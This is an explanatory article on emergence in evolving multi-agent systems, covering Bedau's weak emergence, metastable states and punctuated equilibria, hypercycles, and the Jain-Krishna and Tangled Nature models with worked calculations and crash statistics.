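# Emergence in evolving multi-agent systems: feedback cycles, stable configurations and sudden replacement of relations

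## What emergence, feedback and temporary stability mean here

A multi-agent system consists of many agents that affect one another. An agent may be an organism, a molecule, a computer program or a language model with a task, and it acts, copies itself or changes its behaviour by fixed rules. When agents help or hinder one another's survival, groups whose members support each other can form and last a long time. A different group can then suddenly replace the old one, even though the rules have not changed. Researchers have seen this in many computer models of evolution.

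Researchers usually study these systems with agent-based simulation. The programmer writes rules for the individual agents but none for the population as a whole, and the computer applies those rules repeatedly. *Weak Emergence*, by the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), describes a typical example devised by Norman Packard. Packard's agents move about a flat world in search of food that grows back locally. An agent's genes determine how it responds to what it senses nearby. Agents that find enough food survive and reproduce, sometimes passing on mutated genes. No rule specifies that the population should get better at foraging, but it does. Because the agents eat the food and bump into each other, the strategies already in the population are part of the environment in which any new strategy has to succeed.

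This work belongs to artificial life, a field that Christopher Langton named in 1986. The field studies lifelike processes in software, robots and chemical systems, including processes that no known organism shows. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith complained in 1994 that some of it was "fact-free science". That criticism is serious when a modeller claims to have explained a particular animal or fossil, but less so when the claim is only that a certain mechanism is enough to produce a certain pattern, because a simulation can show this.

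### Types, relations and feedback

All agents with the same inherited description or strategy form a type. A relation is the effect of one type's presence on another's growth. It can be written as a number that is positive for help, negative for harm and zero for no effect. Jensen (2018), in *Tangled Nature*, illustrates this with bananas, monkeys and lions. The signs below follow his account, but the sizes are invented. Each entry gives the effect of the column's type on the row's type.

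| | Bananas | Monkeys | Lions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bananas** | 0 | −1 | +0.1 |
| **Monkeys** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Lions** | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Monkeys eat bananas and lions eat monkeys, which accounts for the four large entries. Lions don't eat bananas, so the bottom-left entry is zero. The small positive entry at the top right reflects Jensen's suggestion that lion manure might fertilize the banana plants.

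A configuration consists of the types present, their numbers and the relations among them. Suppose that 60% of the agents are banana plants, 30% are monkeys and 10% are lions. If we weight each effect on a monkey by the share of the type that causes it, the monkey's prospects are 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5. With 20% banana plants and 50% lions, they are 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, even though the monkey and the table are unchanged. Coevolution is evolution in which each type's success depends in this way on the other types present.

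The full table is larger than any one configuration because it must also include a row and a column for every type that mutation might later produce, such as a monkey too quick for the lions to catch. So the relations at work in a population can change completely just because different types are present, while every number in the table stays fixed.

Feedback occurs when an effect travels round a loop and returns to the type where it began. Positive feedback amplifies a change, and negative feedback counteracts it. To find which kind a loop produces, multiply the signs of its effects, counting help as positive and harm as negative. Bananas help monkeys and monkeys harm bananas, so the product is negative. A larger crop feeds more monkeys, who eat the surplus. Two types that help each other form a positive loop. Two types that harm each other also form one, because whichever gets ahead suppresses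 the rival that was holding it back.

The manure closes a positive loop through all three types, since bananas feed monkeys, monkeys feed lions and lions fertilise bananas. Such a loop can also amplify a decline, because a bad year for bananas means fewer monkeys, then fewer lions, less manure and even fewer bananas. Here the loop is weak (1 × 1 × 0.1), and the two predator-and-prey loops would normally outweigh it. But a system can reorganise itself only if it has some interdependence of this kind. According to Fromm's *Ten Questions about Emergence*, the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby argued that no machine can change its own organisation if each part behaves independently of the state of the others.

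### Weak emergence

In *Emergence in complex networks of simple agents*, Green (2023) calls a pattern or behaviour emergent when a system shows it but the individual components do not. Examples include flocks of birds and market crashes. This definition is adequate for everyday use, but it does not specify how the pattern relates to the underlying rules.

Bedau's definition is stricter. It applies to a system made of small parts, with a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule step by step. Bedau counts every chance event among the outside conditions, so deriving what a random system will do requires knowing the outcome of each chance event as well as the rule.

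His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive. A living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as a two-by-two block of living cells, which never changes. The R pentomino, a pattern of five connected cells, is much harder. It spreads and produces gliders, small patterns that move across the grid for ever. Nobody knows a way to tell whether it will grow without limit except to run it. When run, it settles down after 1,103 steps within a region of 51 by 109 cells.

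Bedau admits that he has no proof that a short cut is impossible in this case. For a particular pattern, "only by simulation" usually means that people have looked for another way and found none. (For the Game of Life as a whole he does cite a mathematical argument that no general short cut exists.)

Critics have objected that a definition based on what one can derive must be about human knowledge rather than the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes this objection to Wilson, among others, and tries to give the notion a metaphysical reading. Bedau's answer is that whether a shorter derivation exists is a fact about the system, and even an infinitely fast calculator would have to go through the steps. In any case, his definition is more stable than the one in *Varieties of Emergence*, which counts a phenomenon as weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the low-level principles,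 so that a pattern might stop being emergent once everyone was used to it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, defenders of strong emergence hold that wholes have fundamentally new causal powers that their parts lack. Unlike weak emergence, this conflicts with the view that physical causes suffice for all physical effects. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little sign that working scientists use it. Artificial life models are not evidence for or against it, because everything that happens in a simulation follows from the program and its inputs.

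### Why a stable state can end without warning

An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that a system approaches from any nearby starting point and stays in unless disturbed. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it.

Maynard Smith supplied the corresponding idea for populations. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if a population that plays it can resist a small number of newcomers playing any other strategy T. Write E(S, T) for the payoff to an agent playing S against one playing T. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, one of two conditions holds:

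- E(S, S) > E(T, S), so that newcomers do worse against the residents than the residents do against each other; or
- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T), so that the two do equally well against residents, but residents do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.

In a simple driving game, drivers score 1 when they meet someone keeping to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. Among people who drive on the left, a left-driver scores 1 and a lone right-driver scores 0, so driving on the left is evolutionarily stable. Driving on the right is evolutionarily stable for the same reason. If drivers copy whichever custom scores higher, both customs are attractors, and the border between their basins lies where exactly half the drivers keep left. An observer cannot predict from the rules alone which custom a country will have, because that depends on its history.

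Maynard Smith's test also doesn't cover large disturbances. A few drivers who stray to the other side soon come back, but if more than half stray at once, the payoffs reverse and the rest follow. A state is metastable if it is stable against most disturbances for a long time, but not forever. A transition is a rapid change from one metastable configuration to another.

A ball in a shallow dip illustrates the timing. The rim is twenty steps above the bottom, and each random kick is equally likely to lift the ball one step or send it all the way back down. The ball therefore needs twenty upward kicks in a row to escape. This takes 2,097,150 kicks on average, although the escape itself lasts only twenty. With a rim ten steps high, the average wait is 2,046 kicks, so doubling the depth of the dip makes the wait about a thousand times longer.

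The kicks that finally push the ball out of the dip are the same size and kind as the rest of those two million kicks. Nothing builds up while the ball stays there, so a ball that has been in the dip for a million kicks is no closer to leaving than one that has just rolled in. Someone who knows the depth of the dip and the kicks can calculate the average wait but still can't predict when the ball will leave.

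Biologists have applied much the same picture to evolving populations. Newman, Cohen and Kipnis (1985), in *Neo-darwinian evolution implies punctuated equilibria*, wrote the change in a population's average trait x over a short time as

dx = F′(x) dt + a dW,

where the first term is natural selection, which pushes the trait uphill on the fitness curve F, and the second is random variation of strength a. Turn the curve upside down and each peak becomes a dip with a ball in it. Lande (1985), in *Expected time for random genetic drift of a population*, likewise found that under appreciable selection a population is likely to drift around its original peak for a very long time.

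The picture of a ball in a dip fits coevolution imperfectly because the dip keeps its shape. In an ecology, the other agents make up the dip, so a single new type can deepen it or remove one of its walls. A system can also stay near one state for a long time without a dip. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* (Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues, 2021) analyses large populations with rare mutations. These populations linger near points that already have a way out, and leave when a beneficial mutation takes over.

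### The fossil pattern behind the models

Much of the interest in such behaviour goes back to a debate about fossils. Darwin expected one species to turn into another gradually and attributed the missing intermediates to an imperfect fossil record. In 1972 the palaeontologists Eldredge and Gould, in *Punctuated Equilibria*, proposed that many of the gaps are real. They argued that a new species evolves quickly in a small population isolated at the edge of its parent species' range, then changes little once it is established. The fossil record in the parent species' home range would therefore show long periods without any trend, followed by the sudden appearance of a species that had evolved elsewhere and migrated in.

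Gould's land snails from Bermuda are a good example of this. For about 300,000 years, an eastern and a western stock of one subspecies lived side by side with little interbreeding. Both then died out, and another subspecies replaced them. It descended from the eastern stock but had been evolving separately around St George's Island.

Eldredge and Gould admitted that they found little hard data for either view and called their own a preconceived picture. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, from 2024, points out that missing layers of rock can make a randomly drifting trait look as if it had jumped. An unchanging trait looks the same with or without these gaps, so long periods of stability are more reliable evidence than jumps. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of the field, reports that every pattern occurs somewhere in the fossil record and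 that sustained change in one direction is the rarest. It also objects to the use of "punctuated equilibrium" as a label for sudden change in anything from languages to education policy.

The objection matters for simulations because Eldredge and Gould's explanation depends on geography, which many of the models don't include. A model that shows long stable periods and short upheavals reproduces the shape of the fossil pattern, but the cause in the model may be quite different.

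### Two questions

In Jensen's own model, Tangled Nature, agents of many types reproduce, mutate and die. Every individual has the same risk of removal in every generation, and births and deaths continue at a steady pace. Yet the configuration hardly changes for long periods and then shifts quickly. This is the puzzle in its simplest form. Why do configurations replace one another suddenly when the rules stay constant? The ball in the dip is one possible explanation, but there are competing ones.

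The other question is what someone who knows the rules can foresee. Fromm guesses that one can predict roughly which kinds of attractor will appear in a complex system, "but not when exactly". Bedau's examples partly support this. Nobody can tell by inspection whether a given random start in the Game of Life will soon produce a glider, but anyone can run many random starts and measure how often it happens.

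Bedau and a colleague ran a sharper test with Packard's foragers, giving each agent a gene for its own mutation rate. They expected evolution to settle on an intermediate rate, low enough to preserve working strategies and high enough to supply new ones, and the rates did fall to between about 0.001 and 0.01. At step 333,333 of one run, they scrambled every agent's foraging genes. Foraging collapsed and the mutation rate rose sharply, as they had expected of a population that had to start learning again, and both later returned to their old levels. They had predicted the direction of each change from earlier runs of the same model, not from its rules.

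## Self-sustaining loops and how one loop replaces another

The loop from bananas to monkeys to lions and back to bananas was too weak to have much effect. In the 1970s the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster studied a far stronger loop, the hypercycle, as a possible step in the origin of life. Early self-copying molecules would have made frequent copying mistakes. Long molecules would have picked up more mistakes than short ones, so only short molecules could have kept their sequence from one generation to the next. But a short molecule can't hold the instructions for more accurate copying. Eigen and Schuster proposed spreading the instructions over several short molecules in a ring. Each molecule copies itself and helps the next one to copy, and the last helps the first. The fastest copier would otherwise displace the others, but in the ring it would lose the help it needs if it did.

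Write y₁, y₂ and so on for the amounts of the molecules. The amount of molecule 2 changes at the rate

dy₂/dt = k₂ y₁ y₂ − φ y₂,

where k₂ is the strength of the help from molecule 1 and φ is a rate of loss that all the molecules share. The first term multiplies the two amounts because copying needs both an original and a helper.

This leaves the ring open to parasites. Suppose a mutant of molecule 2 is helped by molecule 1 but doesn't help molecule 3. Molecule 2 grows at a rate of k₂y₁ − φ per copy and the parasite at k_P y₁ − φ. If k_P is even slightly larger than k₂, the ratio of parasites to molecule 2 keeps rising as long as any of molecule 1 remains. Molecule 2 declines, then molecule 3, which depended on it, and so on round the ring until molecule 1 disappears too and the parasite loses its support. Maynard Smith pointed out this flaw in 1979, according to *Spatial heterogeneity promotes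 coexistence of rock-paper-scissor metacommunities* (2012).

The argument assumes a well-stirred mixture in which every molecule meets every other. In 1991 Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg put the hypercycle on a grid, where molecules could interact only with those nearby. Hypercycles with five or more members formed rotating spiral waves. According to *Spatio-temporal Dynamics in the Origin of Genetic Information*, the molecules at the centre of a spiral produce the offspring that fill the rest of it, so a parasite out on an arm has trouble growing inwards. Selection also acts between whole spirals, which can outweigh a parasite's advantage over its immediate neighbours. Faster diffusion made the spirals larger and more resistant to parasites. Boerlijst and Hogeweg released parasites only after the spirals had fully formed, so their result shows that an established hypercycle can survive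 parasites, but not that one could have developed among them.

### The Jain-Krishna model

In 1998 the physicists Sanjay Jain and Sandeep Krishna introduced a model in which loops survive parasites without any help from space. It describes a pond of chemicals, none of which can copy itself. Some of them are catalysts for others, which means that their presence speeds up the others' production. The model represents each type of chemical as a node in a network and each catalytic relation as an arrow, or link, from the helper to the type it helps. Jain and Krishna, in *Large extinctions in an evolutionary model* (2002), give the rules:

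1. Draw the links at random. For any two different types i and j, a link from j to i exists with probability p. No type has a link to itself.
2. Keep the links fixed and let the populations change until each type's share of the total settles.
3. Remove a type with the smallest share, along with all its links. If several types tie for last place, choose one of them at random.
4. Put a new type in its place, with a small population and with links to and from the other types drawn at random with the same probability p. Then go back to step 2.

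Steps 3 and 4 represent a storm or flood that washes out a rare chemical and brings in a new one. Each pass through the rules is one time step. Jain and Krishna mostly used 100 types and p = 0.0025, which gives about 25 links at the start, or one incoming link for every four types.

For step 2, let cᵢⱼ be 1 if type j helps type i and 0 if it does not, and let xᵢ be type i's share of the population. The shares change according to

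dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xⱼ − xᵢ Σₖ Σⱼ cₖⱼ xⱼ.

The first sum is the help type i gets. The double sum is the growth of the whole pond, and subtracting type i's portion of it keeps the shares adding up to 1.

An autocatalytic set is a set of types in which each member gets help from at least one other member. The smallest is a pair that help each other. Neither can copy itself, but together they grow exponentially. A larger set has a core of loops that sustain the whole, and usually a periphery of types that depend on the core but don't feed back into it. One can follow the arrows from any core node to every other node in the set.

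Peripheral types are parasites in the hypercycle sense, because they receive help but give the core none, yet here they do not harm the core. If a third type gets help from one member of a pair, each of the three ends up with a third of the population. This is because the growth term contains the amount of the helper but not the amount of the type being helped. A type that gets twice as much help as another ends up with twice the population, whereas in a hypercycle its advantage would compound until the other type vanished.

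Jain and Krishna mention unpublished simulations in which they replaced their equation with a hypercycle-type equation. Small loops formed, but each soon collapsed when a newcomer was a parasite, so large networks never developed. The durable networks in their model therefore depend on their original equation as well as on loops.

### How strong is a loop?

Once the shares have settled, all the surviving types grow at the same rate. If Xᵢ is the settled share of type i, and we ignore losses that affect every type equally, this means that

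Σⱼ cᵢⱼ Xⱼ = λ Xᵢ for every i.

A number λ for which this equation has a solution other than all zeros is an eigenvalue of the table of links. The table may have several eigenvalues, each with its own pattern of shares. The pattern for the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, outgrows the rest.

If the network has no loop, λ₁ is 0. If its only loops are simple rings with no links between them, λ₁ is 1. It rises above 1 when loops overlap. For example, suppose 1 and 2 help each other, 2 also helps a third type, 3, and 3 helps 1. The conditions are λX₁ = X₂ + X₃, λX₂ = X₁ and λX₃ = X₂. Substituting the last two into the first gives λ³ = λ + 1, so λ₁ is about 1.32. In one unit of time, a simple pair multiplies its population by about 2.7 (e¹), and this three-node core by about 3.8 (e to the power 1.32).

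λ₁ also measures redundancy. Jain and Krishna, in *Graph Theory and the Evolution of Autocatalytic Networks*, relate it to the number of routes through the network. In a simple ring, each node links to only one other, so there is exactly one route of any given length from each node. In the three-node core, node 2 links to more than one node. The number of routes from node 1 is therefore 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12 as the length rises from one to nine, and the ratio of each number to the one before approaches the core's λ₁, about 1.32. Adding any link to a core raises λ₁ and removing any link lowers it. When λ₁ is 1, there is no spare route, so a single break destroys the loop.

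### From random links to a full network

A run usually begins without any loops, and in this random phase no configuration lasts. In a chain where type 1 helps type 2 and type 2 helps type 3, type 1 has no helper and stays constant, while type 2 grows in proportion to t and type 3 in proportion to t². Type 3 ends up with nearly the whole population, leaving types 1 and 2 with the smallest shares. Eventually step 3 removes one of them, and type 3 loses the support that made it successful.

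A newcomer closes a loop of two with a probability of about p²s per step, where s is the number of types. With the usual values, this happens about once every 1,600 steps. The first loop begins the growth phase. Its members now have large shares and all other types have none, so step 3 can remove only outsiders. A newcomer joins the set if it gets a link from any member, which becomes more likely as the set grows. Growth is therefore exponential, and the set should take about (1/p) ln(s/2), or 1,565 steps, to grow from two types to all 100.

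In *Preferential attachment renders an evolving network of populations robust against crashes*, Samal and Meyer-Ortmanns (2009) checked both predicted times over 1,000 runs. The first loop took an average of 1,107 steps to appear, and the spread took 1,600. The predicted wait for the first loop is too long because the formula counts only loops of two. Including longer loops reduces the prediction to about 1,200 steps.

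The result is a network that random linking would almost never produce. With 100 types and an average of one random incoming link per type, the chance that every type has a helper is about one in 10²⁰. The network's formation depends on removing the least populated type. When Jain and Krishna removed types at random instead, the number of links fluctuated around its starting value.

In the organized phase, every type belongs to the set, so step 3 has to remove a member for the first time since the loop appeared. Most removals take a type at the edge of the periphery, and the set soon recovers. Occasionally, a removal causes most of the network to collapse.

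### A worked example

Suppose that node 1 of the three-node core also helps node 4, and that nodes 4 and 5 help each other. On its own this pair would have a λ₁ of 1. But it is downstream of the core, which means that one can follow links from the core to the pair but not back. With help flowing in from the core, the pair grows at the core's faster rate. The shares settle at these values (they add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding):

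| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Nodes 4 and 5 hold more than half of the population, although the core gets nothing from them. Node 3 has the smallest share. Its only helper is node 2, whose only helper is node 1, and each of these stages divides the share by 1.32. Step 3 therefore removes node 3. If its replacement has no links, two pairs remain, with nodes 1 and 2 upstream of nodes 4 and 5. Each pair has a λ₁ of 1. Leaving out losses, the amounts change as follows:

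- dy₁/dt = y₂
- dy₂/dt = y₁
- dy₄/dt = y₅ + y₁
- dy₅/dt = y₄

To keep the arithmetic simple, start all four at 1. Then y₁ and y₂ both equal eᵗ. Write D for the total of the downstream pair, y₄ + y₅. Adding the last two equations gives dD/dt = D + eᵗ, and the solution is D = (2 + t)eᵗ. The upstream pair's share of the whole is therefore

2eᵗ / [2eᵗ + (2 + t)eᵗ] = 2/(4 + t).

This starts at one half, falls to 10% at t = 16 and 1% at t = 196, and tends to zero. Other starting amounts change these figures but not the outcome.

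Both pairs grow exponentially at the same rate, but the downstream pair also receives a continual contribution from upstream and gives nothing back. Before node 3 disappeared, the same contribution did not let the downstream pair outgrow the three-node core, because the core grew at a rate of 1.32, faster than the pair could alone. The ratio between them therefore settled at a fixed value.

The old core consisted of the links among nodes 1, 2 and 3, and the new one consists of the two links between nodes 4 and 5. A core-shift is an event like this one, in which the old and new cores share no links. Node 3 was a keystone type, meaning a type whose removal would leave a core that shares no links with the old one. It was a keystone only because nodes 4 and 5 were present. Without them, the loop between nodes 1 and 2 would have survived as the core, and removing node 3 would have done much less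 damage.

Jain and Krishna call a loop like the one between nodes 4 and 5 a dormant innovation. It can sustain itself, but it stays in the periphery and displaces nothing until the core weakens to its level.

### Three ways to lose a core

The same event occurred on a larger scale in one of Jain and Krishna's runs with 100 types. The first loop, between nodes 26 and 90, appeared at step 2,854. By step 3,880 every type belonged to the set, and the core had grown to 18 nodes. Around step 4,695 a newcomer closed a loop between nodes 36 and 74 in the periphery, with no immediate effect on the core. The core then lost some of its links, and by step 5,041 its λ₁ had fallen to 1.24. Node 85 was removed next, which left nodes 26 and 90 as a simple pair upstream of nodes 36 and 74, like the two pairs in the worked example. The number of types with any population fell from 100 to 3.

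The network then grew back around nodes 36 and 74. At step 6,062, a new node closed a five-node loop downstream of them. This loop replaced them as the core, and the number of populated types fell from 89 to 32. This time there was no dormant loop to take over, and no removal had weakened the core. A new loop displaces the old core at once if its λ₁ is higher, or if it has the same λ₁ and lies downstream. The second condition applied here, since both loops had a λ₁ of 1.

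Eight steps later the old loop came back. A type whose share falls to zero keeps its links until it happens to be picked in step 3, so the old loop's nodes, 36 and 74, were still there with part of their periphery. When node 32 lost its links, the two loops were disconnected and neither fed the other, so they could coexist. The old loop disappeared again at step 6,212, when the new core's λ₁ rose above 1.

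At step 8,233 the run lost its core. The core had shrunk to a ring of three nodes, step 3 removed one of them, and no other loop existed to take over. The number of populated types fell from 100 to 2, and the network returned to the random phase. Jain and Krishna call this a complete crash.

They compare the takeover by a new loop to the arrival of the car, which ruined the trades that depended on horse-drawn carriages. They compare the dormant loop to animal body plans that arose more than 520 million years ago but became important only after the Permian extinction, about 250 million years ago. These are analogies, and the model doesn't test whether the same mechanisms caused either historical change.

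### How often each one happens

Jain and Krishna ran the model for a total of 1.55 million steps, with 100 types and p = 0.0025. They defined a crash as a step in which more than half of the types lost their whole population. Of the 701 crashes they counted, 612 were core-shifts. With a stricter threshold of 90% of the types, 226 of 235 crashes were core-shifts.

They also counted every drop in the number of populated types, large or small, that began with an autocatalytic set in place. The table gives both counts, and the mean losses come from this wider one.

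| What happened to the core | Crashes | All drops | Mean number of types lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete crash | 136 | 136 | 98.2 |
| Takeover by a dormant loop | 235 | 359 | 62.2 |
| Takeover by a new loop | 241 | 524 | 48.2 |
| Only part of the core changed | 79 | 9,851 | 2.2 |
| Core unchanged | 10 | 115,584 | 1.05 |
| Total | 701 | 126,454 | |

The disturbance was the same size in each of these steps, with one type removed and one added. In more than 99% of the drops, at least part of the core survived, and the typical loss was one or two types. When the core changed completely, the typical loss was around half the network or more.

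A core-shift does not always cause a crash. Of the 1,019 core-shifts in the wider count, 407 eliminated 50 types or fewer. The size of the loss depends on how much of the old network is downstream of the new core. This is why takeovers vary so much in size (the standard deviation is about 26 types for both kinds), while complete crashes hardly vary.

Recoveries are much slower than crashes. After a takeover, the network starts growing again immediately because a working loop is already in place, and the growth takes a period set by 1/p, or 400 steps. After a complete crash, growth can't restart until a new loop forms by chance.

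### Why λ₁ is a sign of fragility

In his doctoral thesis, *Formation and Destruction of Autocatalytic Sets in an Evolving Network Model* (2004), Krishna compared the networks just before the 701 crashes with all the fully autocatalytic networks in the same runs. The mean λ₁ was 1.07 before a crash, against 1.43 for all fully autocatalytic networks. λ₁ was exactly 1 just before each of the 136 complete crashes.

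A low λ₁ is dangerous partly because the core has no spare routes. Jain and Krishna give a second reason in *Crashes, Recoveries, and 'Core-shifts' in a Model of Evolving Networks* (2002), which is that λ₁ affects which type is removed. A type with a single helper has a share equal to its helper's share divided by λ₁, so when λ₁ is above 1, shares shrink along each chain leading away from the core, and the smallest are usually at the tips. In the worked example, if node 3 had been the only helper of a sixth node, that node would have had an even smaller share than node 3, and step 3 would have removed it and left the core intact.

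When λ₁ is 1, dividing by it leaves the shares unchanged, so they no longer shrink along the chains, and core nodes tie with the tips for the smallest share. The core therefore loses its protection when losing a node would damage it most.

The nodes whose removal sets off a crash have about as many links as other nodes. At the 612 core-shifts, the removed nodes had an average of 2.25 links, counting both directions, compared with 2.27 for all nodes. Their removal mattered because of their position in a small core, which had 6.3 nodes on average. A list of the best-connected types would therefore be a poor guide to the keystones.

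The waits between crashes also depend on the state of the core. Excluding recovery from the previous crash, Krishna found a mean wait of 1,088 steps, with a standard deviation of 1,581 and a range of 1 to 16,625. For the ball in the dip, whose chance of escape never changes, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean. The wider spread here suggests that the risk changes over time, as expected if networks with a high λ₁ are safe for long periods and those with a low λ₁ collapse soon. Krishna warns that 701 crashes may be too few to establish the distribution accurately.

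A network close to collapse therefore tends to look different from a safe one, even though the disturbances are the same. But an observer can't predict from λ₁ exactly when the crash will come, because that depends on which of the tied nodes is picked in step 3 and on the new node's random links. Calculating λ₁ also requires knowing every link in the network.

### What changes when the assumptions change

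Newcomers in the original model choose their links at random, which strongly affects how often crashes occur. Samal and Meyer-Ortmanns changed the rule so that newcomers were more likely to link to types that already had many links, while keeping the average number of new links the same. They ran each version 25 times, for 100,000 steps each. The original rule produced 1,160 crashes, close to the rate Jain and Krishna had found, while the new rule produced 6.

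Under the new rule, most newcomers with links attach to the core, because the well-connected types are there. In a single run of 100,000 steps, 2,970 newcomers strengthened the core, compared with 728 under the original rule, and 26 created a dormant loop, compared with 92. The cores had about as many nodes as the largest ones in the original model but far more loops, so they had very few keystones.

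Which rule is closer to reality probably varies from case to case. Samal and Meyer-Ortmanns point out that some of the best-connected molecules in living cells, such as ATP, also seem to be among the oldest, which is indirect evidence that newcomers attached to well-connected molecules. Jain and Krishna accept that in real systems a newcomer's links depend on what is already there. Their figure of one crash in about 2,200 steps is therefore a result for newcomers with random links, not for autocatalytic sets in general.

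The number of crashes also depends on the number of types. In single runs of 100,000 steps with the original rule, Samal and Meyer-Ortmanns counted 113 crashes with 40 types and 44 with 100 types. They kept the average number of links per newcomer the same, so the difference doesn't come from denser linking.

The model also assumes, for simplicity, that every link helps. Krishna tried a version in which a link could help or harm, with a strength anywhere between −1 and 1. The same three phases appeared, as did crashes and recoveries. In his example, which began with about 25 links of each kind, the number of helpful links rose to several times its starting value, while the number of harmful ones fell to about ten. So the model's behaviour does not depend on leaving out harmful links, although they make it harder to analyse. The mathematics that guarantees a settled state no longer applies,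 and in fewer than 0.2% of the networks the shares oscillated forever instead of settling.

Letting the link strengths vary also removes the exact ties on which the worked example depends. A pair whose links have strengths a and b has a λ₁ of √(ab), and two separate loops almost never have exactly the same value. If the links between nodes 4 and 5 had a strength of 0.9 and those between nodes 1 and 2 a strength of 1, the upstream pair would have remained the core after the loss of node 3. With the strengths reversed, the downstream pair would still have taken over. According to Jain and Krishna, simulations with variable strengths behave much like the original.

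The crashes are sudden partly because of how the model treats time. Jain and Krishna calculate the settled shares by algebra, which amounts to waiting forever between floods. In the worked example, the upstream pair's share fell only as 2/(4 + t), so an observer inside the pond would have seen a long decline, but the model records it as a single step. In the 2001 preprint of *Large extinctions in an evolutionary model*, they remark that some of the sharp drops should spread over several steps if the wait were limited. Preliminary simulations with a limited wait gave broadly similar results.

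*Multiscale Dynamics of an Adaptive Catalytic Network* (2019) contains a proof that, when the model's links are fixed, the shares settle from almost any starting point. The formulas for how long the first loop takes to form and spread remain conjectures, supported by approximate calculations and simulation. Some published variants of the model are not mathematically well defined, according to the same paper.

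Researchers have also applied the model beyond chemistry. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, suggests that the nodes could be species, companies, banks or political bodies. The growth equation is doubtful for many of these, because it assumes that a node loses nothing by helping another. A bank that lends to one customer has less to lend to another. If recipients compete for a limited supply of help, parasites may become dangerous again, as they are in the hypercycle.

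The model also relies on turnover from outside. If the floods stopped, the shares would settle and never change again. Jain and Krishna tried removing every type below a fixed share at each step, instead of exactly one type, and the behaviour was similar, but that rule also forces rare types out. The Tangled Nature model has no rule that singles out rare types.

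## Long quiet periods and sudden change in the Tangled Nature model

In *Tangled Nature: a model of evolutionary ecology* (2001), Christensen, di Collobiano and colleagues kept the physical surroundings constant and gave every agent the same chance of dying, so that any upheaval would have to come from the agents' effects on one another. Their model has no equivalent of the floods in the Jain-Krishna model. The name Tangled Nature alludes to the "entangled bank" of plants, birds, insects and worms at the end of Darwin's *Origin of Species*.

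### The rules

A type is a string of L binary digits, each +1 or −1, which can be thought of as genes. L is usually 20, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible types, and nearly all of them are absent at any given time.

For any two types S and S′, a fixed number J(S, S′) gives the effect of one agent of type S′ on one agent of type S. *Aging and species abundance in the Tangled Nature model of biological evolution* (Hall, Christensen and colleagues, 2002) gives each relation a 0.25 probability of being non-zero, with random size and sign if it is. J(S, S′) and J(S′, S) can differ, so two types may help each other, harm each other, or have a relation in which one benefits and the other is harmed. A type has no effect on itself. The full table would have about a trillion entries, so the program calculates each entry from the two types' strings when needed and always gets the same result.

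The basic model sets relations at random, so two types that differ in one digit may have completely different relations to other types. This is unrealistic, because similar species such as chimpanzees and orang-utans should have similar relations to most other species. Jensen reports that several groups have built versions in which similar types have similar relations, and that the overall behaviour stays much the same.

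An agent's prospects depend on a weight function. If n(S′) is the number of agents of type S′ and N is the total population, then

H(S) = (k/N) Σ J(S, S′) n(S′) − μN,

where the sum runs over all types. The first term is the average effect of the whole population on an agent of type S, multiplied by a constant k that sets how much relations matter. The second term represents competition for shared resources. It is the same for every type, and it grows with the population. A larger μ means a harsher environment.

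The probability that the agent reproduces when its turn comes is

p(S) = 1/(1 + e^(−H(S))).

This is close to 0 when H is very negative, exactly 0.5 when H is 0, and close to 1 when H is large.

One time step goes as follows:

1. Pick an agent at random and remove it with probability d.
2. Pick an agent at random and, with probability p(S), replace it with two copies of itself.
3. Flip each digit of each copy with probability u, the mutation rate.

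A generation is N/d time steps, the average time it takes to remove as many agents as the population contains. With 1,000 agents and d = 0.2, that is 5,000 steps, during which each agent gets about five chances to reproduce. For a standard run, Jensen uses k = 14.3, μ = 0.005, d = 0.2 and u = 0.0125.

### A worked example

Leave mutation out for the moment. Christensen and colleagues then describe the average change in the number of agents of type S by

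dn(S)/dt = [p(S) − d] n(S).

A type holds steady only if it is absent or if p(S) = d.

Suppose that two equally common types, the residents, help each other with J = 0.5. Each makes up half of the population, so the first term of H is 14.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.575. Births balance deaths when p = 0.2, which requires H = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386. Therefore

3.575 − 0.005N = −1.386,

and N is about 992. If the population rises above this, competition lowers everyone's chance of reproducing and the numbers fall back.

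Now one mutant appears, and both residents help it with J = 0.4. Because the residents make up nearly the whole population, the first term of the mutant's H is 14.3 × 0.4 = 5.72. Subtracting 4.96 for competition gives H = 0.76 and p = 0.68, compared with p = 0.2 for the residents. The mutant line may still die out by chance while it has only a few members, with probability 0.2/0.68, or about 29%. Otherwise it grows roughly elevenfold in the first generation.

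What happens to the residents depends on the mutant's effect on them, which the calculation has not yet included. The table shows three possible values for this effect. The middle column gives the residents' chance of reproducing when the mutant has reached 10% of the population and the total is still 992.

| Mutant's effect on each resident | Residents' p at that point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 0.24 | All three coexist, with the mutant at 27% and N at about 1,109 |
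| 0 | 0.15 | The residents die out, and N falls to about 277 |
| −0.4 | 0.09 | The same, but faster |

Each of these values would have been in the table of relations from the start of the run. While no agent of the mutant type existed, its n was zero, so the value had no effect on any other agent. An observer who measured every relation among the living agents could not have told the three cases apart.

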